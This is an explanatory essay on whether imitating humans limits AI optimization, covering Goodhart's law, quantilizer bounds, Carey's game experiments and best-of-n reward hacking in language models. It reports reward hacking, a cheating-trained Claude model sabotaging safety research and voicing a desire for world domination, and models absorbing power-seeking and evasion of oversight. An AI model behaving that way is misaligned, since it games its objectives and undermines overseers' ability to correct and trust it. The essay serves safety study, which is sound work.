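# Imitation of humans as bounded optimization: the quantilizer analogy and its limits

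## The argument that copying people limits optimization

In AI safety, human imitation means building a system that predicts what a person would do in a given situation and then does it. The more familiar design searches for the action that scores highest on some goal. Imitation appeals to some safety researchers because people seldom push a goal as far as it will go. They stop when the result looks good enough, when they run out of time, or when the next step seems strange. A copy that stopped in the same places could pursue a badly chosen goal without doing the damage that a more thorough pursuit would do. The idea is closely related to a mathematical model called the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random among the better-scoring actions in a trusted distribution. Pure imitation is its mildest setting, in which the agent draws from the whole distribution and ignores the scores.

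### A maximizer and a human trader

Suppose an investment firm wants an agent to make money on the stock market, and measures success by the account balance. The balance is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the firm wants, which also includes staying within the law and having a working market to trade in next year. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A maximizer's policy always takes the action with the highest proxy score. The example comes from *New paper*, in which the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced its researcher Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers. In that example, the maximizer has no regard for whether it accidentally causes a market crash. The balance includes no penalty for a crash, and a crash can be very profitable for whoever has bet on one.

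A human trader given the same account and the same instruction would probably do some reading, make a few dozen ordinary trades and end with a modest gain or loss. Most traders would never think of crashing the market, some would think of it but be unwilling to do it, and nearly all would lack the means. It makes no difference to the firm which of these reasons prevents a crash, at least as long as the trader is human.

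The maximizer's trouble is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimizes the proxy hard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and that Strathern later broadened the point into the version most people now know, that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) lists four variants from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The extremal variant matters most for imitation. In the ordinary range of trading, a higher balance usually means a better trader, and the link breaks only at values that ordinary trading never reaches.

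*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain why a search would reach such extremes. If the objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. The trading agent's objective includes the balance but not borrowing, legality or market stability, so the agent is free to borrow heavily, break the law or destabilize the market if that increases the balance.

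The collapse does not always happen. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which the outcome depends on how often very large values occur in the real goal and in the proxy's error. If very large true values are more common than very large errors, hard optimization stays useful. But designers rarely know beforehand which case applies, which is much of the reason for wanting an agent that keeps to familiar actions.

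### How to copy a trader

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the behaviour of a demonstrator, the person or group it copies. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. The firm records each situation the trader faces (prices, holdings, the news on the screen) together with the action the trader takes, such as buying 200 shares or doing nothing. Engineers then train a model on these pairs. For each recorded situation, the model outputs a probability for every available action, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the action the trader took. To act, the finished imitator computes these probabilities for the present situation and draws one action at random according to them. If the trader sells in one out of five such situations, so does the copy. Each action changes the situation, and the imitator then repeats these steps for the new one.

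This procedure does not use the account balance. The balance influences the result only through the trader, who was trying to raise it. The random draw also matters, because an imitator that always took the most probable action would follow a different policy, without the trader's occasional lapses.

Engineers need a number for how close the copy comes to the human distribution, the probabilities with which people would take each action in that situation. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a human distribution P and a copy's distribution Q it is

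KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. Say the trader buys with probability 0.8 and sells with probability 0.2, while the copy buys with probability 0.6 and sells with probability 0.4. The divergence from trader to copy is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), which is 0.2301 − 0.1386, or 0.0915 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms; with logarithms to base 2 the answer comes out in bits, here 0.132.) Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The order matters: from copy to trader the same figures give 0.1046 nats. Training a model to predict recorded actions pushes down the first of these, the divergence from human to copy.

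### The argument in steps

With these terms the case for imitation is short.

1. The worst Goodhart outcomes require extreme actions, far outside what anyone ordinarily does in pursuit of the proxy.
2. People almost never take such actions.
3. A faithful copy gives each action about the probability that a person would give it.
4. So the copy almost never takes them either.

The conclusion follows, but it depends heavily on how much error "about" and "almost" allow. The first premise is reasonable for a single decision but weaker for a great many, since a market can also fall because thousands of agents make the same unremarkable sale at once. The third premise is harder to check than it looks. Suppose the trader makes an ordinary trade with probability 0.9999 and one that could wreck the market with probability 0.0001, while the copy makes them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The copy is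 a hundred times as likely to do the harmful thing. Yet the divergence from trader to copy is only 0.0095 nats, about a tenth of what the harmless disagreement over buying and selling produced. Measured from copy to trader, it is 0.036 nats, nearly four times as much. An imitator can therefore predict people very well on average and still be badly wrong about the rare actions that matter to the argument.

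### Origins of the proposal

The 2016 agenda treats the two halves of the idea as separate problems. Taylor and colleagues think writing down a complete goal by hand looks impossible, so under the name "robust human imitation" they offer a substitute goal, "do what a trusted human would have done", given time to think. If a system optimized this correctly, they argue, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had access to the system's capabilities. This gives some assurance about the system's aims but little about its restraint, because a person with the capabilities of a powerful machine could do far more than a person without them.

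They also saw practical problems with imitating humans. A system that treated imitation as a goal to pursue in the world might operate on the trusted human's brain to find out what that person would have done. One training method they considered trains the imitator against a second model that tries to tell its answers from a human's. If the second model can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn only to be grammatical. For hard tasks, such as designing a new type of jet engine, an imitator might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to build than a system that does the engineering directly.

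MIRI's other problem, "mild optimization", is only about restraint. A system told to make 1,000 paperclips might spend every resource it had on making sure it had made 1,000. Satisficing, which means accepting any plan that clears a set threshold, is an obvious remedy, but it can still allow extreme plans. If the order is for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan the system considers might be to make as many as physics allows, and that plan clears the threshold. A human distribution restricts the actions themselves rather than just the score they must reach, so imitation looked like a candidate for mildness as well as for good aims. MIRI suggested using actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them as the starting point for a quantilizer.

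Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, proposed the simplest version in a 2019 online post, *Just Imitate Humans?*. Researchers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, present them with images, videos and audio files, and let them respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes would be the actions, and everything between keystrokes would be an observation. The researchers would then take the policy that best explains the record, freeze it, and run it. Cohen hoped that many such copies, running much faster than human thought, might be enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. In the comments he described the training objective as minimizing the KL divergence from the human policy to the imitation policy, though he found it easier to think of the process as Bayesian updating on what the humans did.

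One commenter objected that imitation is especially likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself plans towards a goal. Cohen agreed, but considered this the purpose of imitation. He argued that humans are limited optimizers, so a good copy should be "a weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive mesa-optimizer", and that if training produced no optimizer at all, something would have gone very wrong. He and Marcus Hutter made the point more cautiously in an appendix to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), where they expect an imitator to act mostly as its mentor would.

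Much of the remaining discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?* was about whether anyone would build an accurate copy of a human before dangerous AI arrived, not whether the copy would be safe. A commenter argued that the dangerous systems would come first, because a copy accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than a generally capable AI and needs more expensive data. Cohen answered that an agent trained for reward has to model the world, which includes people, and that an agent trying to take over would need a good model of how people reason about strategy. He conceded the commenter's point for narrow tasks, since a chess program needs no model of a human.

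### Three ways the argument can fail

Human limits may not carry over to the copy. Some of the trader's restraint comes from character and some from inability, and a record of trades does not separate the two. A machine that calculates faster, or that makes the trader's good moves without the slips, could be a stronger agent than the trader even though each of its moves looks human. Cohen's critic went further, arguing that unrestricted planning is probably simpler for a model to learn than human planning with its shortcuts and blind spots, so training might produce unrestricted planning first and the human restrictions later, or never.

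The argument's second weakness is that the people being copied may behave badly. Taylor and colleagues noted in passing that demonstrators are "often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues develop the point for language models in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They expect a model trained on human text to absorb malicious behaviour and the full range of human goals, including self-preservation and power-seeking (acquiring resources, influence or freedom from oversight because they help with almost any goal). The model also learns to predict every type of person in the text, so a particular context can lead it to imitate a very specific and unpleasant one. The second premise may therefore be false of the person the model is copying at that moment, even if it is true of people on average.

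An imitator may also start out accurate and become less so, because its own actions lead it into situations its training data doesn't cover. A single odd purchase leaves it holding a portfolio the trader never held, and it must then guess what to do next because the record contains no examples. The environment can also change in response to the imitator. Taylor and colleagues give the example of spammers, who rewrite their messages once a filter is running, so that the guarantees based on the filter's training data no longer apply.

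### How developers train current language models

Developers of today's most capable systems begin with imitation. This partly contradicts what the commenters of 2019 feared, which was that accurate copies of people would arrive too late. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict what comes next in a document. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (February 2026) explains that to continue dialogues and stories accurately, a model must learn to simulate the human-like characters in them. A pretrained model can serve as a crude assistant if a user writes the request as a dialogue and lets the model fill in the assistant's part. Pretraining is behaviour cloning in which the actions are words and the demonstrators are the people whose writing is in the training data, along with the characters they made up.

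Developers call the average prediction error at this stage the loss. It equals the KL divergence from the text's true distribution to the model's, plus a constant for the text's inherent unpredictability, so on a fixed set of text a lower loss means a closer copy. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity, a common form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, some seven times as fast. The models are quickly getting better at predicting text, at least of that kind.

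Post-training comes next and works differently. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not depend on it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others, teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, names three main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on chosen examples and is still imitation, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift towards synthetic data, so the model may now be imitating another model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used for tasks with factually correct answers, such as mathematics and programming.

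The third premise of the argument does not hold for the last two methods. A reward is a proxy, and reinforcement learning makes whatever earns it more probable, whether or not any person would have done it. Goodhart's law then applies in its usual form. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* cites experiments in which a model's performance by a gold-standard measure rose and then fell as training optimized a learned reward more strongly.

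The share of computing that goes to this second stage can be small. For the larger model in Olmo 3, a family of open models, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) for the shared base, which was trained entirely by forms of prediction. The further post-training that made it a reasoning model took about 97,000, or 8% of the two together. Yet reinforcement learning added 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and 5 or 6 on complex reasoning, compared with the stage before it, so the amount of computing is a poor guide to how far a model has moved from its starting point. The share may also grow with scale. In the small models of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of computing to give reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million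 parameters to about 28% at 680 million. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a frontier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

It is unclear how much of a model's imitation of humans remains after this training. Anthropic holds that pretraining gives a model many human-like characters and that post-training mostly refines one of them, the assistant. If so, some human restraint could survive training for reward, along with human vices. When Anthropic's researchers trained the company's model, Claude, to cheat on coding tasks, it also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, apparently because it had inferred what sort of person cheats. Anthropic is less confident that this account is complete or will remain true. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the company expects it to keep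 growing and worries that this will make models less like the characters they started from.

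## Quantilizers and what their guarantee says about imitation

The claim that a copy of a person would "almost never" do something extreme is hard to use without a number. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, presented at an AI conference workshop in 2016, provides one by limiting how many times more likely an agent is than a person to take any given action.

### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives a probability to each available action. It ranks the actions by expected proxy score, keeps the best-scoring ones that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and draws one of these at random in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore draws from the top 10% of actions, measured by probability rather than by count. If an action lies across the cutoff, the quantilizer keeps just enough of its probability to bring the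 total to q. With q = 1 it discards nothing and imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among actions with some base probability.

The table works this out for an invented trader on a single morning. Profits are in thousands of dollars.

| Action | Expected profit | Human trader (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
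| Do nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an undervalued stock | 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Borrow to make a large bet | 9 | 0.0499 | 0.0998 | 0.499 | 0.99 |
| Cause a crash and bet on it | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Average profit rises from about $2,200 for the human to $8,000 at q = 0.1 and $18,900 at q = 0.01. The crash accounts for an eighth of that average at q = 0.1 and more than half at q = 0.01.

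The bound takes only a few lines to prove. Write B(a) for the base probability of an action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. An action wholly above the cutoff gets B(a)/q, an action on the cutoff gets less, and an action below it gets nothing. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, meaning the harm that the proxy leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

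Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01. If the cost is 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for all others, this becomes a bound on the chance of a catastrophe. For example, if 1 human action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a 0.1-quantilizer takes such an action at most 1 time in 1,000. The table shows that the bound can be exact, because the crash is the top-scoring action and its probability is multiplied by the full 1/q.

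The introductory post *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* calls the chance of something extreme minuscule, which is true only if the rate at which humans do it is small compared with q. For a catastrophe that humans cause 1 time in 10,000, the bound is 1 in 100 at q = 0.01. At q = 0.0001 the bound reaches 1 and gives no protection.

The designer does not have to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where the pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected any of them. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. And it warns that adjusting q seems to keep improving performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The trader's profits follow the same pattern, since the profit figures don't show when the gains start to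 come mostly from the crash.

### Why this rule and not another

Suppose a designer doesn't know the true cost function, and so requires the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost function. MIRI reports that Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of all policies that meet this requirement.

The proof has two parts. First, a policy that took some action a more than B(a)/q of the time would violate the condition for a cost function that is zero everywhere except on that action, so every permitted policy gives each action a probability of at most B(a)/q. Second, the policy with the highest expected proxy score under this cap is the quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

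This also explains why a quantilizer keeps the actions with the very highest scores, which looks odd in the table if those scores are the suspicious ones. An answer to the online question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* is that a quantilizer maximizes a lower bound on true utility, under a particular assumption about how far the proxy can be from the truth. The assumption does not connect hidden cost with high scores, so removing the top actions would lower the score without improving the worst case. The theorem is for designers who don't know what to suspect. A designer who has reason to think the proxy gets rapidly worse near the top, for example because they suspect crashes, may do better to cut off the top.

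A more familiar way to keep an agent close to people is to subtract a penalty for the KL divergence from the base distribution. Unlike quantilization, this puts no fixed cap on how much more likely any single action can become. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places the two methods in one family. If the penalty depends on the largest ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the base probability, the best policy is a quantilizer. If the penalty is the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each base probability by e^(score/γ), where γ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the trader in the table, with γ = 100, this raises the probability of the crash from 1 in 10,000 to about 68%.

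### When hidden effects can also be good

The guarantee depends on the assumption that hidden cost is never negative, meaning that an action can turn out worse than its score suggests but never better. Suppose instead that 1% of a trader's actions do hidden harm worth 100 and another 1% do hidden good worth 100. The harms and benefits cancel, so the trader's average hidden cost is zero, and a bound of ten times that average is also zero. But if the harmful actions have the top scores and the beneficial ones have low scores, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the harmful ones 10% of the time, never takes the beneficial ones, and loses 10 on average. MIRI mentions this as a known weakness, noting that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

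The guarantee requires an upper limit on hidden benefit, but not on hidden cost. Hidden costs can be arbitrarily large if people incur them rarely enough to keep the human average low. A commenter on the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* therefore wrongly claims that the guarantee disappears if hidden cost has no upper limit.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions. In this framework, the agent's true performance is the explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, plus an implicit reward I, which the designer left out. The human demonstrations have an average implicit reward of at least −k. The rationale is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but should then show them in practice. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how high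 and how low the implicit reward can go.

- If I has an upper limit, so that unstated effects can be very bad but only moderately good, quantilization has the best guarantee. With an upper limit of c, the expected implicit reward is at least −k/q − c(1−q)/q. At q = 0.1 this is −10k − 9c, so every unit of possible hidden benefit takes nine units off the guarantee.
- If I has a lower limit of −c, so that unstated effects can be very good but only moderately bad, a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 has a worse guarantee than one of the two extremes. A maximizer is sure of the highest available U minus c. An imitator is sure of the human average of U minus k. The designer should take whichever is larger.
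- If I has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee, the human average of U minus k. For any other strategy there is some implicit reward that makes its expected performance as bad as one likes.

The last case is the most favourable to imitation. Any change to the human probabilities makes some actions more common and others rarer. We cannot rule out from the demonstrations that an action that became more common carries a huge hidden loss, balanced by a huge hidden benefit on one that became rarer. This case also looks most like the real world for an agent with wide powers, since ordinary actions can have large and distant consequences of both kinds. For a narrow task, such as running a warehouse, it may be reasonable to assume that the unstated effects are mostly bad.

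Carey's analysis also counts against the common method of choosing the single action with the highest weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behavior. When actions vary continuously, a human has zero probability of taking exactly the action the agent chooses, so there is no limit on how bad that action's hidden effects could be.

### Pure imitation is the setting q = 1

The guarantee is nearly trivial for exact imitation. An exact copy of the human distribution is a quantilizer with q = 1. It performs no selection, so its expected hidden cost equals the human expected hidden cost. This holds whether the hidden effects are good or bad, because the copy produces them in the same proportions as humans do. If 1 in 10,000 human actions is catastrophic, so is 1 in 10,000 of the copy's. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the human rate of catastrophic actions and on how many actions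 the copy takes.

The word "exact" matters because the guarantee is relative to the distribution the agent actually starts from. The flawed copy described earlier took a market-wrecking action 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, and a 0.1-quantilizer built on it could take that action 1 time in 10. Selecting for high scores can find the copy's mistakes and make them more frequent, as happens in language models trained for reward.

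A copy can also be a poor starting point without being dangerous. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku, but not by the method a person uses. If the AI learns to imitate how people fill in the grid, it will rarely produce a solved puzzle, and neither will a quantilizer that starts from that imitation, unless q is very small. A very good copy can instead leave the quantilizer nothing to select from. If the model predicts one purchase by the trader with near certainty, the top 10% of the distribution is that same purchase.

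### People as rough quantilizers

The quantilizer analogy can also be applied to how the human arrived at the action. People commonly think of a few options and take the one they like best, which is already a mild form of selection. A model trained to imitate the chosen actions inherits that selection without having to generate or compare options itself.

Best-of-n sampling gives a simple model of this. Suppose n ideas come to the trader independently, each idea is action a with probability G(a), and the trader takes the best of the n. The trader can only take action a if it was among the ideas, so the probability of taking it is at most n × G(a), which is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. If an idea for crashing the market comes up once in 40,000 ideas and the trader considers four ideas each time, the trader will act on it at most once in 10,000 decisions. The cap holds however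 the trader ranks the ideas, including by personal ethics. A decent trader who thought of crashing the market would rank the idea last and act on it far less often than the cap allows.

Best-of-n stays a little closer to the starting distribution than the matching quantilizer does. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that its KL divergence from that distribution is at most ln(n) − (n−1)/n. For n = 4 this is 0.64 nats, against 1.39 for a quantilizer with q = 0.25. If there are no ties, the best of four beats a fresh random idea 4 times in 5, and the quantilizer does so 7 times in 8. This is because best-of-n has no sharp cutoff, so when all four ideas are poor, the trader still takes one of them.

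This analysis describes a simplified person and proves nothing about real ones. Real ideas are not independent draws. People think of an option, see what is wrong with it and improve it, and several rounds of this can amount to much stronger selection than the number of options suggests. Most importantly, the options considered must be ordinary. A professional fraudster also chooses among a few ideas, but if 1 idea in 100 would do serious damage, choosing the best of four can raise this to nearly 4 decisions in 100. A trader who picks from a shortlist produced by powerful optimization software selects only mildly, but the options are already extreme, and a copy of that trader would inherit those extremes.

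The value of q also depends on the baseline. A copy adds no selection to the trader's actions, so q is 1 relative to those actions but roughly 1/n relative to the n ideas the trader chose from. If an engineer adds a 0.1-quantilizer to a copy of someone who already takes the best of four ideas, the limit relative to the original ideas is 40 times rather than 10.

### The price of selection

Quantilization yields rather little improvement for the computation it takes. Restricting a distribution to its top fraction q applies log2(1/q) bits of selection, where each bit halves the remaining candidates. This is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and about 20 bits at q = one in a million. A system that can only generate actions and score them needs around 1/q samples to find one in the top fraction q, so each additional bit doubles the number of samples needed.

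*Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes building the base distribution by prompting a language model trained on human text to write as a good person describing how they would carry out the task. A single sample then gives the answer of a random good person, or perhaps of someone who only thinks they are good. Such a system is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because hardly any human text would accomplish either.

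One could ask the model to imitate an extremely capable good person, such as a leading biologist, or take many samples and keep the best. Either step increases the risk. The simulated biologist might invent something very useful that also makes engineered pandemics easier. With enough samples, the model might write as a biologist more capable than any living one, or as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that training a larger model for longer would probably be a more efficient way to gain ability.

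In a reply to the post, one reader objects that this argument uses the wrong comparison. The reader says quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, in cases where the human distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The reader worries less about the statistics of filtering than about the training distribution being unsafe to begin with. To save compute, the reader suggests, engineers could train a second model on the filtered outputs, so that the extra sampling is needed only once. This seems right but incomplete. The 1/q bound can be good for someone who would otherwise run a maximizer and bad for someone who would otherwise run a plain imitator.

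Another commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its imitation of a pretty good biologist slowly improves. If each round retrains the model on the better half of its outputs, the small changes compound, and after ten rounds an output can be up to 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as it was originally. The post's author was not reassured by the gradual pace, and thought there might well be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous model.

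### Selecting again and again

The same multiplication happens when an agent acts many times, which is the other weakness MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a trader decides ten times a day whether to make a large sale and does so 10% of the time, independently at each decision. The trader makes ten large sales in a day with probability 10^−10. If large sales have the highest proxy score, a 0.1-quantilizer applied separately to each decision makes a large sale every time. Ten large sales in a day, which the trader would almost never make, are now certain, and the bound on whole sequences has loosened from 10 to 10^10.

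The per-decision guarantee protects well against harms that add up across decisions, but gives almost no protection against harms that come from a combination of them. If each sale does a small amount of damage regardless of the others, the human causes an average of one unit of damage a day and the quantilizer causes ten, so the ratio is still 10. If the damage comes only from making all ten sales together, because the market cannot absorb them, the ratio is 10^10.

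The remedy is to rank whole policies, or whole sequences of actions, and select only once. For example, if an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, with a uniform base distribution and a higher total being better, selecting the top eighth for each number separately forces both to be at least 0.875. Those pairs become 64 times as likely as they are under the base distribution. Selecting the top eighth of pairs instead allows any pair that totals at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely. But the agent then has only 3 bits of selection for both choices together. An agent that selects separately at each of ten decisions can stay within a factor of 10 overall by using q = 0.79 or so each time, which discards roughly the worst fifth of its options. Over a thousand decisions, it can discard only about the worst 0.2% each time.

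Even ranking whole policies can fail if the base distribution weights them poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations, such as a household robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. Their quantilizing agent tries every situation, picks one at random from those with a reward above a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of situations have false rewards and good situations are common, its average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while agents that maximize reward can have a loss close to 1 under the same conditions.

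Most real agents can't stay in one place and collect reward, so the natural extension is to pick at random among high-reward policies. Everitt and colleagues point out that this usually gives no good guarantee. There may be a thousand ways of walking to the same shower, in which case most high-reward policies make the same mistake. They address this by ensuring that the candidate policies get their reward from different situations. A human base distribution would also help, because few people spend the day in the shower, but only if the designer has data on how people spend whole days.

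Pure imitation avoids the multiplication, because 1 to the power of ten is still 1. This is an advantage over even very light quantilization, but only an exact copy has it. If a copy overstates the probability of each step in some harmful sequence by 10%, a ten-step sequence becomes about 2.6 times as likely and a hundred-step sequence nearly 14,000 times as likely.

### Is a quantilizer a maximizer in disguise?

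One critic argued that quantilization amounts to maximization with a limit on the length of the strategy's description. The critic claimed that a quantilizer with q = 2^−n does about as well at its goal as a perfect maximizer that can only use strategies describable in n bits. If so, quantilization barely improves on the older idea of restricting how much a powerful AI can output, which safety researchers had mostly found inadequate.

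If the base distribution favours short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy has a base probability of about 2^−n, so the quantilizer does at least as well as that strategy. Conversely, if a pseudo-random generator produces a long list of strategies, one in the top 2^−n will probably appear within the first 2^n or so. Its position on the list takes about n bits to write down, so the maximizer can specify it and do at least as well as the quantilizer's cutoff. Both results hold only up to a fixed number of extra bits. At q = 0.1 that number could easily exceed the 3.3 bits of selection, so the comparison is of little use for mild quantilizers.

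A more serious problem is the base distribution. The first half of the argument assumes that short programs are likely, but people do not choose actions by program length, and a short program can be very destructive. One can repair the argument by giving each action a description length of log2(1/B(a)), where B is the human distribution, so that common human actions have short descriptions. A maximizer limited to n bits could then use only actions that people take with probability at least 2^−n. Even if it took one of these every time, it would make that action at most 2^n times as common as it is among people, which is exactly the quantilizer's cap. With a human base distribution, the objection therefore restates the guarantee.

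MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its work to a maximizer as long as doing so is highly unusual under its base distribution. That was a fair assumption for a stock trader in 2016, but it is false for a programmer whose recorded actions include writing and running optimization software every day. A system that copies or quantilizes that programmer may start a powerful search as part of its ordinary work.

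### Tests on games

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. The quantilizers ranked recorded human attempts by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and learned to imitate that fraction by behaviour cloning.

In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach the finish as quickly as possible, but the proxy measured how far to the right it was at each moment. The human data consisted of 901 trajectories, which are records of whole attempts. In Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot has to keep going and move forward, and the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 trajectories in about four hours. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, while the true goal was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce and score indefinitely. The 380 trajectories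 came from an existing collection of human Atari games.

Agents trained only to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these maximizers on the true goal in every task.

The quantilizers compared much less favorably with plain imitation than with the maximizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore fits the comparison with the maximizers better than the comparison with the imitator. The results also did not follow the theory. The guarantee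 requires the hidden reward to have an upper limit, which it had only in Video Pinball, but quantilization did best in Hopper.

The small amount of data probably explains part of this. The top 1% of the recordings is about 38 attempts for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and about 4 for Video Pinball, which is very little data for learning to play pinball from pixels. The theorem assumes that the agent can sample exactly from the top fraction, but a real quantilizer has to learn to imitate that fraction from the examples left after selection.

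### Best-of-n in language models

More recent tests use language models, where best-of-n is routine. The model writes n responses to a request, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) notes that the method remains widely used, although recent theory had suggested that it uses its samples poorly and is open to reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the scores. The base distribution is a trained language model and only partly human, but the mathematics is the same, so these studies show what happens to hidden errors as selection gets stronger.

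*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates reward training with an example that applies equally well here. A model produces a good output with probability 0.49, a mediocre one with probability 0.49, and a bad one with probability 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy correctly ranks the good output above the mediocre one, but it gives the rare bad output the highest score. Best-of-n and the matching quantilizer give the following results on these figures.

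| n (or 1/q) | Bad output, best-of-n | Average acceptability, best-of-n | Bad output, quantilizer | Average acceptability, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.808 | 4% | 0.880 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.844 | 8% | 0.860 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.808 | 20% | 0.800 |
| 50 | 63.6% | 0.582 | 100% | 0.400 |

Both methods improve results at first, because they remove mediocre outputs faster than they increase the share of bad ones, but both end up worse than no selection. Best-of-n does best with four samples, and from nineteen onwards it does worse than a random response. Light selection beats pure imitation here, but only because the designer of the example knows how much selection is too much.

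*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall in true reward is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n, and gives a procedure for finding the best selection strength. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments with standard best-of-n, while its own method, which is pessimistic about unfamiliar responses, kept improving as the number of samples grew. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, 2025) proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n can be optimal if the base model covers good responses well enough, but that it suffers from reward hacking when n is large.

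*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) quantifies the gain and the possible loss from choosing the best of n responses with a proxy scoring model. The chosen response beats a fresh one, according to the proxy, with probability n/(n+1), but the loss in true reward can grow like ε√n, where ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error. Going from 4 samples to 400 raises the win rate from 80% to 99.8% and can make the loss ten times as large. The loss grows more slowly than the factor of n in the quantilizer bound because a proxy with a small root-mean-square error cannot be badly wrong about many responses.

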